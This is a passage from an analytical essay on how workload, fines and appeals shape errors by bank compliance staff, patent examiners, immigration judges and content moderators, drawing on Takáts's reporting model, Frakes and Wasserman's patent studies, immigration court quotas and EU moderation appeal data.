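where p is the probability that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government would uncover laundering without a report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time.

| | Laundering | Legal | Share that is laundering |
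|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Looks normal | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

Suppose filing a report costs $100 and I is 10%. If the fine is above $37,000, reporting even a normal-looking transaction is cheaper than risking the fine, because 2.7% × 10% × $37,000 is about $100. The bank then reports all 1,000 transactions. Its reports include every case of laundering, but the share that involve laundering falls from 31% to 10%, which is what investigators would get by picking transactions at random.

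If the fine is too low, the bank won't examine transactions at all. If examining each one costs $20, a bank that examines all 1,000 and reports the 260 suspicious ones spends an average of $46 per transaction on examining and filing. It avoids fines on 80 of the 100 laundering cases, which saves an average of 8% × 10% × F per transaction. Examining transactions is therefore worthwhile only if F is at least $5,750. Between $5,750 and $37,000, the bank examines everything and reports only what looks suspicious.

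Takáts calls the result an "Information Laffer curve", in which prosecutions first increase as fines rise and then fall back to where they started. The example holds fixed how hard the government investigates (I), but the full model lets the government choose. In that model, fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because the government will investigate more and the bank will start reporting everything at a lower fine. If I doubles to 20%, that fine drops from $37,000 to $18,500.

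Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the upper limit to $55,500. It would also give the bank a reason to care about false positives, which otherwise take up only the time needed to file them. A false positive may harm the customer more than the bank. Takáts mentions Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, whose bank falsely reported him for money laundering.

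The argument depends on reports being too short to convey how suspicious the bank is. If a bank could honestly mark each report as a strong or weak suspicion, investigators could start with the strong ones, and the extra reports would do much less damage. But a bank that feared a fine might mark too many reports as strong.

Takáts's evidence is limited to American totals. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This is consistent with the model, but prosecutions also depend on budgets and priorities, and a few annual figures can't show which of these explains the decline.

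*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test, using Italian data. It compared changes in reporting at banks that had an inspection with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then took action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence that more pressure doesn't always produce worse reports. Takáts's model could still be right, because in it more pressure improves reporting until fines get too high, and Italian banks may not have reached that point.

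### What decides the direction of error

A bank can report too many of the alerts it reviews and still review too few. US Bank expected to file 47% more suspicious activity reports in 2009 than in 2007, while it was ignoring alerts that should have led to reports. Takáts's model treats examining and reporting as choices made by one bank, but a compliance chief can save money by limiting alerts while analysts protect themselves by reporting the ones they see. A regulator could then learn very little about either problem from the total number of reports.

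The size of a fine matters less if the bank doesn't expect to pay it. By 2005 the authorities had fined AmSouth Bank $50 million for failing to file reports, but US Bank still kept its caps. More investigators would have cost it money every year, while it would be fined only if the OCC discovered the caps. Bank officials kept I low in the formula by hiding them.

Workload explains why Bank of America stopped investigating claims, but paying every claim would have been as quick as denying those that met an indicator. Who bore the losses helps explain why the errors went against customers. The bank promised cardholders that they wouldn't be liable for unauthorised transactions if they reported them in time, so paying false claims could cost it money. Cardholders bore the loss from wrongful denials, at least until regulators stepped in.

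If closing an alert requires a long justification, an analyst may find it easiest to file a weak report. In September 2025, Treasury official John Hurley acknowledged that banks had complained of an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for decisions not to report, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

Under the joint guidance that followed in October, banks don't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, and if they choose to, a short statement is enough in most cases. They also don't have to review a customer separately after each report they file, or report a transaction just because it is close to $10,000, the amount above which they must report cash transactions. The Treasury wants banks to spend less time on what FinCEN (2025) called "low-value activity" when it announced the changes.

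This makes closing an alert less work relative to reporting it, so banks will probably file fewer defensive reports and perhaps fail to report more suspicious activity. The effect may be small, because the guidance clarifies existing law and a bank can keep its own stricter rules. Comparing the number of reports before and after October 2025 won't be enough to tell whether the guidance helped. A bank could also have a second team review a random sample of closed alerts without knowing the first decision. The sample could include alerts from below the cut-off, which US Bank used to check but later stopped checking.

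## Patent examiners and immigration judges

Coinbase decided to redo about 52,000 rushed reviews, but its regulator didn't report how many decisions changed. Records from the US Patent Office allow a better comparison. The Office limits the hours an examiner can spend on each application, lowers that limit at each promotion and assigns applications more or less at random. Researchers can therefore follow one examiner's decisions as the available time shrinks, which the moderation studies could not do. American immigration judges also worked to explicit targets, but the evidence on how those targets affected their rulings is much weaker.

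### Fewer hours at each promotion

A patent examiner compares an invention with "prior art" (earlier patents and publications). The examiner can refuse an application for lack of novelty if one earlier document already covers the invention. Refusing it as obvious takes longer, because the examiner usually has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. An application gets 19 hours on average, including correspondence with the applicant.

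The hours allotted for an application depend on the technical field and on the examiner's grade in the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. Each increase in grade cuts the hours by about 10 to 15%, so a GS-14 examiner has roughly half as long as a GS-7 examiner for the same application.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, published in 2017, used these cuts as a natural experiment. They collected more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Simply comparing senior with junior examiners would have been misleading, because the people who stay and win promotion may have been more lenient from the start. The study therefore compares each examiner with the same person at other grades:

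chance of a grant = examiner + year + grade + error

The examiner term controls for each examiner's usual leniency, and the year term controls for anything that affected the whole Office in a given year. The grade term then measures the change that comes with promotion.

| Grade | Hours for an application in artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Same, also allowing for years of service |
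|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so both estimates are large. The estimate in the last column is lower because examiners also became more lenient during their first few years of service, whatever their grade. The two effects are hard to separate. Someone who joined in 2000 has five years' service in 2005, so a model that already accounts for the examiner and the year has little variation left for estimating the effect of experience. Frakes and Wasserman addressed this by grouping service into two-year blocks, which treats a person with two years' service like one with three. Overall, they estimate the effect of halving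 the time at 10 to 19 percentage points.

### Why less time leads to more patents

The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and state a ground for refusal within the allotted hours has to grant one. Granting also takes less work, because a notice of allowance needs almost no justification.

An examiner could in theory save time by writing a vague refusal. Frakes and Wasserman doubt that many do, because the applicant would respond and the examiner would have to work on the application again. A weak refusal also invites an appeal, and the Patent Office counts unreasonable refusals as errors when it reviews examiners' work.

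A simple model shows what this does to the decisions. Let v be the share of applications that deserve a patent, and s the chance that an examiner finds and states a good ground for refusing one that doesn't. If examiners never refuse a deserving application, then

grant rate = v + (1 − v)(1 − s)

Suppose half of all applications deserve a patent and examiners catch 80% of the rest. They grant 60 in every 100, of which 10 are mistakes. If a cut in hours lowers the share they catch to 60%, they grant 70, of which 20 are mistakes. In this example, a 10-point rise in the grant rate, close to the study's lower estimate, doubles the number of invalid patents, and all of the extra errors are false negatives.

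Examiners' refusals changed as this account predicts. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14, obviousness fell by five percentage points as a share of their grounds for refusal, from an average of about 45%. The other grounds, which mostly take less time to establish, did not decline in the same way. Examiners also seem to have searched less. In the patents they granted, the share of cited prior art that they had found themselves, rather than received from the applicant, fell by five points, or by two after adjusting for years of service. This second measure is rough because it excludes refused applications.

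### Other explanations for the rise

Examiners' grant rates jumped at each promotion and then eventually drifted down. Examiners in their ninth year or later at GS-14 had a grant rate over five percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to find grounds for refusal more efficiently, until the next cut in their allotted hours sets them back. The pattern counts against experience alone as the cause of leniency, because grant rates should then climb steadily between promotions. It also counts against higher pay, because examiners get raises within a grade too, and those raises don't reduce their hours.

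Examiners who rose quickly tended to have lower grant rates than those who rose slowly, which makes it less likely that the Office was promoting people just as they became more generous. Senior examiners also didn't appear to receive stronger applications. The share previously filed in Europe or Japan stayed about the same across grades, and the share from large companies stayed about the same from GS-11 upwards.

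Supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. Junior examiners need a senior colleague to approve their decisions, a requirement that loosens during GS-13 and ends at GS-14. But grant rates rise by 14.8 points before it first loosens, according to the study's larger estimate. Supervisors may still have relaxed informally at earlier promotions, but this would explain the observed pattern only if they relaxed at each promotion and then gradually became stricter again, which seems unlikely.

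### Whether the extra patents were bad ones

A higher grant rate is a problem only if the additional patents should have been refused. The rate might instead be higher because examiners with more time used it to find poor reasons for refusing good applications. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents issued by American examiners at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those issued at GS-7, against an average of 44%. Foreign examiners also make mistakes, but there is no obvious reason their mistakes would depend on the American examiner's grade.

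In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used renewals instead. Owners have to pay to keep a patent in force, and after eight years they were 42 percentage points less likely to renew one issued at GS-14. The extra patents can't explain all of that fall. They made up only about a quarter of grants at GS-14, so even if owners had renewed none of them, the average renewal rate would have dropped by about 26 points at most. Something else must also have lowered renewals, so the foreign decisions are better evidence.

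The study estimates that giving every examiner as many hours as a GS-7 would reduce the number of patents by 40,000 to 45,000 a year. This assumes that senior examiners would use the extra time as junior ones do. They might not, especially if they have spent years learning to work quickly.

### Drug patents and two extra hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, ran a sharper test using drug patents. A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first and later seeks "secondary" patents on features such as a capsule or a new dose. These later patents can delay cheaper generic versions. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a broader search and more judgment. A shortage of time should therefore harm the review of secondary patents more.

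This time the researchers knew the exact day of each promotion. They compared the patents each examiner issued in the year before promotion with those issued in the year after, and checked whether the European Patent Office had allowed the same inventions. For secondary patents, the European success rate fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion, from an average of 86%. For active ingredients it fell by 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The sample contained only 162 observations of active ingredients, but the difference between the two kinds of patent was statistically significant.

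The European success rate was flat before the promotion, stayed low for several quarters afterwards, and then moved back towards its old level. This is consistent with examiners adapting to shorter hours, but also with examiners working especially hard to win a promotion and easing off afterwards.

A February 2010 reform, in which the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, helps to separate these explanations. For a GS-14 examiner, who had under 18 hours for a drug patent, the increase was about as large as the cut that comes with one promotion. After the reform, the European success rate rose for secondary patents but not for active ingredients. Because the reform involved no promotion for examiners to work towards or react to, time is the most likely cause.

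Promotions also did less damage when European examiners had acted first. In those cases, the American examiner could have read the European search report, which would have reduced the need for the lost hours.

### The case against giving examiners more time

The law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that examining every patent application thoroughly may waste money. Owners take so few patents to court that it could be cheaper to let judges deal with the bad ones that matter. So even if short time limits cause examiners to make errors, giving them more time might not be worth the cost.

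Frakes and Wasserman tested this by estimating the effect of giving examiners 50% more time to review secondary drug patents. In their estimate, the savings in litigation alone exceeded the cost of the examiners' extra hours. One year of more careful reviews would also bring forward generic competition by a total of 16.9 years across all the affected drugs. But they accept that lower expected profits could discourage companies from developing new drugs, which might outweigh the benefit to patients.

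Drugs are also an unfavourable case for Lemley's argument. Owners had gone to court to assert 39% of the secondary patents in the sample, so litigation was common. We can infer little from the calculation about fields in which almost nobody sues.

In *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, their advice to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) acknowledged that on a fixed budget, more time per application means fewer applications decided. One of their suggestions avoids this reduction by giving senior examiners more time and junior ones less, keeping the average the same. They also warned that separating the effects of experience and promotion is "a very challenging statistical exercise", and asked the Office to run controlled experiments. The Office could, for example, randomly choose which examiners keep their old hours for a year after a promotion.

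### A quota of 700 cases for immigration judges

US immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone, and many of their cases involve asylum claims. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department. In 2018, EOIR introduced a performance plan that required each judge to complete 700 cases a year, or about three per working day. The plan also required a "remand rate" below 15%, where a remand is a case that an appeal board or federal court sends back to the judge for another decision. Judges also had to meet at least half of six deadlines without doing very badly on any of them.

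The plan doesn't define what the 15% is a share of, which matters as much here as it does for overturn rates on platforms. If the losing side appeals 40 of a judge's 700 decisions and six are remanded, the remand rate is 15% of appeals, which misses the target, but under 1% of all decisions.

The judges' union, NAIJ, published results for the year to September 2019 in *Immigration Judges Quotas and Deadlines Data Analysis FY 2019*. The table combines its figures with the plan's thresholds for three of the measures.

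| | Satisfactory | Needs improvement | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases completed | 700 or more: 37% of judges | 561 to 699: 20% | 560 or fewer: 43% |
| Remand rate | Under 15%: 83% | 15% to 20%: 6% | Over 20%: 11% |
| Full hearings finished on the first scheduled date | 95% or more: under 2% | 75% to 95%: 28% | Under 75%: 70% |

Under the plan's rules, 70% of judges would have been rated unsatisfactory on the last measure alone. NAIJ found that 378 of 380 judges missed at least one requirement, though this test is stricter than the plan, which let judges miss some deadlines. Judges' totals ranged from 36 to 2,087 cases, largely because they handle very different kinds of case. A quota that ignores this puts most of its pressure on the judges with the slowest cases.

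Judges don't seem to have completed more cases on average after the quota. Before it, they averaged 678 a year, according to a Justice Department figure in CBS News' *Trump imposes production quotas for immigration judges*. The union's data imply an average of about 652 in 2019. The two figures may cover different kinds of judge, and new judges who served only part of the year would lower the 2019 average, so comparing them is not a fair test of whether the quota worked.

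### What the quota rewarded

Granting asylum and ordering deportation both complete a case, so the quota didn't directly favour either. It discouraged continuances, postponements that give someone time to find a lawyer or collect documents. A judge who postponed a full hearing on the day it was due to take place also risked missing the target for finishing on the first scheduled date.

Refusing a postponement tends to favour the government, because an asylum seeker has to prove the claim and will probably lose without enough time to gather evidence. With a patent, the burden of proof is on the examiner, so the applicant wins if the examiner runs out of time. If pressure led both judges and examiners to look at less evidence, judges would wrongly refuse more claims and examiners would wrongly grant more patents.

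The union's figures can't show whether this happened, because they cover targets met and missed, not postponements or outcomes. The rating year ended on 30 September, so a test may be possible. If the quota changed rulings, judges who were just short of 560 or 700 cases in August should have refused more postponements in September than judges who had already passed those thresholds. The two groups' asylum decisions could be compared in the same way if the cases were similar.

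### From quotas for judges to crowded courtrooms

The chief immigration judge suspended the individual measures on 19 October 2021, in a message that appears in AILA's *Imposing Numeric Quotas on Judges Threatens the Independence and Integrity of Courts*. The backlog had grown from 680,000 cases in February 2018 to 1.45 million, according to ABA Journal's *DOJ lifts Trump-era case quotas for immigration judges*. The backlog also depends on how many new cases the government brings, so its growth doesn't prove the quota failed.

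New measures followed in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR issues policy memorandum 25-47 specifying agency adjudication priorities* (2025). The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given ‘performance metrics’* reported that Jennifer Peyton, a judge the administration had fired that July, found it odd that the measures applied to whole courts and, unlike the 2018 plan, did not target individual judges. She also called them unachievable for understaffed courts.

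The pace has since risen sharply. EOIR (2026) announced that the immigration courts completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in the year to September 2026. Around 740 judges decided asylum cases that year. If they completed nearly all of these cases, they averaged about 1,300 each, almost twice the old quota.

Part of the increase comes from how courts schedule cases. ABC News' *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes "mega" hearings, in which one judge has more than 50 cases scheduled. Courts held over 1,300 of these in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Many people now get little more than a month's notice of a hearing, down from about six months, and record numbers miss their hearing and receive a deportation order.

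On one day in Harlingen, Texas, a judge had about 90 cases. Most took less than five minutes, and the judge turned down requests for more time, including some from people without a lawyer. The Justice Department told the reporters that judges still handle cases fairly, and that delays hurt immigrants with valid claims. That harm is serious, because these immigrants can wait years for an answer.

Immigration judges refused 94% of asylum claims in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Both the faster pace and staff turnover may have contributed. Over two years, 279 judges had left or been fired, and only 43% of those deciding asylum cases in 2026 had served before the present administration. But of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three quarters also became stricter, by an average of 33 percentage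 points. They had less time, but they had also seen colleagues lose their jobs, and the policies and the mix of cases may have changed. The national share of claims granted had already fallen from over 50% to 32% before January 2025, at a time when judges had no individual quota.

### The cheaper outcome and the right to appeal

Time pressure and the risk of appeal both push a patent examiner toward granting. A grant takes less work than a refusal, and the applicant can appeal only against a refusal. A competitor may challenge a bad patent in court, but usually years later.

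An immigration judge can finish a case most quickly by ordering the deportation of someone who misses a hearing. The Associated Press watched a judge in Utah read out a dozen names and order all of those people deported, with no right of appeal. They can still ask the court to reopen their cases, but each order counts as a completed case and carries little risk of a remand.

When both sides attend, either can appeal to the board, and an immigrant who loses there can usually go on to a federal court. Under the 2018 plan, a judge who rushed a difficult refusal could therefore get credit for a completed case but later have the decision remanded. The ceiling on remands gave judges a reason to be careful, but only about decisions that someone was likely to appeal. Most judges had more to gain from speed, since 83% were under the ceiling and only 37% reached 700 cases.

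The Indian moderator who could remove a post in two steps but needed four to reduce its visibility had a similar reason to avoid the slower outcome. A platform can change that by redesigning a menu, but the presumption in favour of patent applicants is set by law, so the Patent Office would have to give examiners more time or help them search faster.

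## Appeals and complaints as a measure of moderation

A patent applicant can appeal a refusal, while anyone harmed by a bad patent usually has to go to court years later. Appeals on social media are often lopsided in the same way. TSPA's *User Appeals* explains that the most common appeal comes from the person whose post or account the platform penalised. Some platforms also accept appeals from people who reported a post, usually because the platform left it up. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets both kinds of user appeal, but someone who objects to another person's post must do more before appealing.

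### Who appeals and who doesn't

When platforms remove a post, they often send the uploader a notice with an appeal link, so objecting may take only one click. Someone harmed by a post that stayed up has to find it, report it and wait for an answer before they can appeal. The subject of a false rumour may not even use the platform, and the victim of a scam may not realise for weeks that it was one. If nobody reports a post and no classifier flags it, there is no decision to appeal against.

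The harm may also be spread across many people. A misleading post might harm each of 10,000 viewers only slightly, which gives none of them much reason to complain.

Even where reporters can appeal, few may do so. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 such appeals from EU users of its platform Tumblr in the second half of 2025. Automattic classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest a decision on an earlier report. It approved one of the other nine, which is 11% of valid appeals and less than 1% of all appeals.

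Organisations can make some of the complaints that individuals do not. EU users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body certified under the DSA, such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. In the year to March 2026, 39% of the eligible disputes it received were requests to take content down, 44% concerned suspended accounts and 16% concerned the user's own removed posts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). But three civil society groups that look for hate speech submitted over 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases about posts left up that the centre could review.

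### An overturn rate in numbers

Suppose reviewers decide 10,000 posts, of which 1,200 break the rules. They remove 1,000, including 100 that they should have left up, and leave up 9,000, including 300 that they should have removed. Users appeal 30 of the 100 wrongful removals and 90 of the 900 correct ones. The appeal team also makes mistakes, and reverses 25 of the 30 wrongful removals and 3 of the 90 correct ones. The overturn rate is therefore 28 out of 120 appeals, or 23%.

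In the example, 10% of removals are wrong. The overturn rate is higher because users are three times as likely to appeal a wrong removal as a correct one. This assumption is reasonable, since TSPA notes that blatant rule-breakers seldom appeal. The 300 missed violations don't affect the overturn rate.

Now suppose the reviewers want fewer reversals and remove only the 600 clearest posts, 20 of them wrongly. The table shows the result if users and the appeal team behave as before.

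| | Original approach | Only the clearest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 20 |
| Missed violations | 300 | 620 |
| Appeals | 120 | 64 |
| Reversals | 28 | 7 |
| Overturn rate | 23% | 11% |
| Precision | 90% | 97% |
| Recall | 75% | 48% |

The reviewers avoided 80 wrongful removals by missing another 320 violations. A manager who saw only the appeals would think that moderation had improved a lot. This trade-off could be the right choice only if a wrongful removal does more than four times as much harm as a missed violation.

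The gap between the overturn rate and the true error rate depends on who appeals. Let e be the share of removals that were wrong, a the chance that a user appeals against a wrongful removal and b the chance that a user appeals against a correct one. If the appeal team never made mistakes,

overturn rate = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

This equals e only when a and b are the same. With the figures above, it gives 25%.

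A platform can therefore change its overturn rate by redesigning the appeal form. TSPA says that a single "Appeal" button attracts many more appeals, even from people with little chance of winning, while a longer form filters out some of those appeals. If a new button brought in another 300 appeals against correct removals, and the team wrongly granted ten of them, the overturn rate would fall from 23% to 9%, even though reviewers had made the same 100 wrongful removals.

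The reversal rate on appeal can be too high after a platform relaxes a rule. Platforms often judge appeals under the current policy, so they will reverse some removals that were correct at the time. The rate can also be too low if the appeal team uses the same tools and information as the first reviewer, because it will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

### European figures and their denominators

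The published European figures differ partly because they are shares of different things.

| Source | Share overturned | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own appeals, first two years of the DSA | 30% | 165 million decisions that users appealed |
| Out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | 52% | Closed cases, from over 1,800 disputes the bodies reviewed |
| Appeals Centre Europe, year to March 2026 | 59% | 2,907 decisions made after seeing the content |
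| Appeals Centre Europe, including default decisions | 88% | All 10,285 decisions |

The first two rows come from the European Commission. It also reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than because someone had reported the content as illegal. The 30% figure therefore mostly measures how well platforms apply their own rules.

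Meta's precision of around 91% on Facebook implies that about 9% of its actions there are wrong. The 30% overturn rate covers a different set of services, but by the formula above, both figures could hold on a single platform if users were about four times as likely to appeal against a wrongful action as against a correct one.

The last row of the table includes 7,378 cases that Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default, because the platform didn't send the content within 30 days. These cases don't show whether the platform had been right. About 5,000 of them seem to have concerned suspended accounts. The centre could review fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35% of them, its lowest rate for any type of dispute. Counting defaults as overturned decisions would raise that rate to about 98%.

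Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms sometimes claim they can't find the content, or send only the text of the user's profile. Some also claim that repeated sharing of possibly violating content falls outside the law, which the centre thinks is wrong. A platform loses little by not replying, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. The Commission doesn't say whether its 52% includes default decisions.

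Among the cases it reviewed, the centre overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up. People bring the cases they expect to win, so these aren't error rates for the platforms as a whole, but comparing the two rates within one policy area can still be informative. On restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals and none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. On hate speech, it overturned 35 of 77 removals (45%) and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up (70%). This suggests that platforms are too strict on restricted goods and too lenient on hate speech, though a different mix of complainants could also produce this pattern. With appeals from uploaders alone, only the problem with restricted goods would have been visible.

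The hate speech result also depends on who chose the cases. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed in cases from digiQ, a Slovak group. Most of these posts were in Slovak, and had either got past the platforms' automatic filters or never been assessed at all. Platforms may well be worse at moderating Slovak, but a group that knows the language and the rules is also good at choosing strong cases.

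### Meta's extra review for prominent accounts

Prominent users have ways to get a decision reviewed besides the appeal form. Large customers often reach a platform through an account manager, and platforms tend to recheck a decision once it is in the news, according to TSPA. Meta also has a programme called cross-check, which is meant to prevent wrongful removals from such accounts. When a reviewer or a classifier judges that a listed account's post breaks the rules, the post stays up until other staff have reviewed it, whereas most people's posts would come down immediately.

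The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its decisions, examined Meta's cross-check programme in 2022. Meta told the board that a decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average, according to the board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. PBS's *Meta oversight board says VIP moderation system needs major overhaul* gives an average of 12 days for American users and mentions up to five separate checks. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* reports that Meta aimed to remove violating posts within 12 hours to five days, but one review took 222 days.

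Edelson and colleagues found that Facebook posts get most of their engagement within two days, so delays this long undo most of the benefit of removal. The board blamed some of the delay on a backlog that formed because Meta selected more posts for extra review than its staff could handle.

Meta's main reason for cross-check was the number of mistakes it would otherwise make. It made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million errors a day. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says that the company built the system to prevent over-enforcement. Meta told the board that it particularly wanted to protect posts by people such as journalists in conflict zones and community leaders who warn of violence. It also argued that users have a strong interest in seeing what their leaders say.

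Meta also listed "business partners", including news publishers, musicians and health organisations, partly for commercial reasons: a wrongful removal could cut them off from their customers and damage Meta's revenue and reputation. Meta told the Oversight Board that it preferred under-enforcement to over-enforcement for cross-checked posts "due to the perception of censorship".

This preference reverses the incentive that critics saw in Germany's fines. If wrongly removing a celebrity's post costs Meta nine times as much as leaving a violation up, then under the same formula, it should remove the post only when it is more than 90% likely to break the rules. Meta counts only its own costs, so it may leave out much of the harm to people who see the post.

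Extra review might also produce better decisions, because the staff who do it can consider context and apply exceptions, such as newsworthiness, that ordinary reviewers can't. But the board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than others. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of the difference in treatment comes from better judgment and how much from leniency.

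The board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to separate accounts it protects for human rights reasons from those it protects for business reasons, where possible. It refused to let people apply to join the lists because it expected applicants to try to exploit the process. It also said it had changed its systems so that it could make decisions faster, and it renamed the list-based part of the programme in 2024.

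The preference was still apparent in September 2026, when New Mexico took Facebook to trial over its statements about privacy. Meta's longtime head of content policy testified that leaving up some violating posts for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than wrongly removing a prominent account's post (Law360, *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*). Mark Zuckerberg disputed that the list contradicted the company's public statements that violating content must always come down (Law360, *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*). The jury found against Facebook, but the trial centred on the Cambridge Analytica data breach, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the extra review is justified (ABC News, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users about privacy protections*, 2026).

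### Davy's case for measuring errors directly

Davy, a former data scientist on a trust and safety team, uses Meta's figures on adult nudity to show how much an outsider can learn from appeals data. In late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions against adult nudity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy infers that at least some of the extra actions were unjustified.

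Meta's decisions look better by appeals per action, which roughly halved, but worse by the share of appeals that succeeded, which more than doubled. The share of all actions that were successfully appealed rose slightly, if at all. Meta probably removed more harmless posts than before, but its error rate may have hardly changed.

Davy wants platforms to have people judge samples of content and to publish precision and recall. He or she compares missed violations to crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists have to estimate unreported crimes from surveys, but a platform has a record of every post and can sample posts directly.

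European law requires platforms to report very little about the accuracy of their moderation. The DSA requires "indicators of accuracy" only for automated moderation. Davy finds that the other figures it requires closely resemble those companies were already publishing voluntarily when the Commission consulted them in 2020. The law also created a public database of moderation decisions, which had over nine billion entries by October 2024. But Keller (2024) points out in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that the database doesn't include the posts themselves, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a decision was right.

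Meta has started publishing its precision since Davy complained that it didn't, but precision covers only the posts Meta acted against. Recall is harder to estimate because violations are rare among the posts that stay up. *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia) proposes stratified sampling to reduce the cost of labelling. The platform uses a classifier to group posts by how likely they are to break the rules, has people label a sample from each group, and weights the results by group size.

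In the worked example, labelling a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,000 posts left up would give an estimate of about 300 misses, with a standard error of about 48. Suppose a classifier picks out 900 suspicious posts that contain 240 of the misses. Labelling 500 of these and 500 of the rest, both chosen at random, reduces the standard error to about 32. A simple random sample would need nearly 2,000 labels to do as well. The classifier doesn't have to be good enough to make moderation decisions. A poor one only makes the estimate less precise, provided that people also label posts from the low-scoring group.

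In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall figures. Facebook objected that ambiguous cases would complicate the measurements. Davy replies that the company already used these measures internally. The objection still has some merit, because the labels used to calculate the figures can change when labellers get new training, as happened with Meta's estimates of nudity on Instagram. A platform could partly address this problem by also publishing how often its labellers disagreed.

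### What appeals do better than samples

Appeals can restore users' posts, which measuring precision does not do. In the first two years of the DSA, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions after users appealed. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred the nipples as Meta's rules required. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the decision, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

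Appeals are also an efficient way to find wrongful removals. In the worked example, a random sample of 120 removals would contain about 12 wrongful ones, while the 120 appeals contained 30. Users may also explain context the first reviewer didn't have. TSPA adds that appeals show which rules people misunderstand and tend to concern decisions that matter to the people affected.

The number of successful appeals is a useful warning sign, even though it is a poor estimate of the error rate. If successful appeals suddenly double in one policy area, the platform has a good reason to sample the removals there. The experts who advised Facebook in 2019 similarly wanted it to publish its reversal rates, but not as "the sole public metric of accuracy".

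A successful appeal is a remedy only if the platform acts on it. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' cases, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The posts are therefore still up in most of the cases it decided in the groups' favour.

### Do overturn rates change what reviewers do?

There is strong evidence that overturn rates can mislead. Part of it is arithmetic, and the European figures show that counting default decisions can raise an overturn rate from 59% to 88%. The evidence that overturn rates change reviewers' decisions is much weaker, because none of these figures compares reviewers who are held accountable for reversals with reviewers who aren't.

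Cross-check comes closest to showing how complaints affect enforcement. Meta accepted more missed violations to avoid wrongful removals that powerful people would complain about. But its managers built that preference into the system, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer with an ordinary queue becomes more lenient after losing a few appeals. Keller reports that time-based measures are notorious for encouraging moderators to favour rules they can enforce with one click, which matches what researchers saw in India, but this concerns speed rather than appeals. The limit on remands gave immigration judges a reason to avoid decisions that someone might appeal, but the published results don't show whether they did.

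Reviewers may hardly notice appeals if another team handles them weeks later and nobody passes on the results. They have a strong incentive to avoid reversals only if managers count each reversal against the person who made the decision. Where users who report a post can't appeal, leaving it up never leads to a reversal, so a reviewer scored only on reversals would do best by removing nothing. Scoring reviewers on how often an auditor agrees with them would counteract this, because the auditor also marks missed violations as errors.

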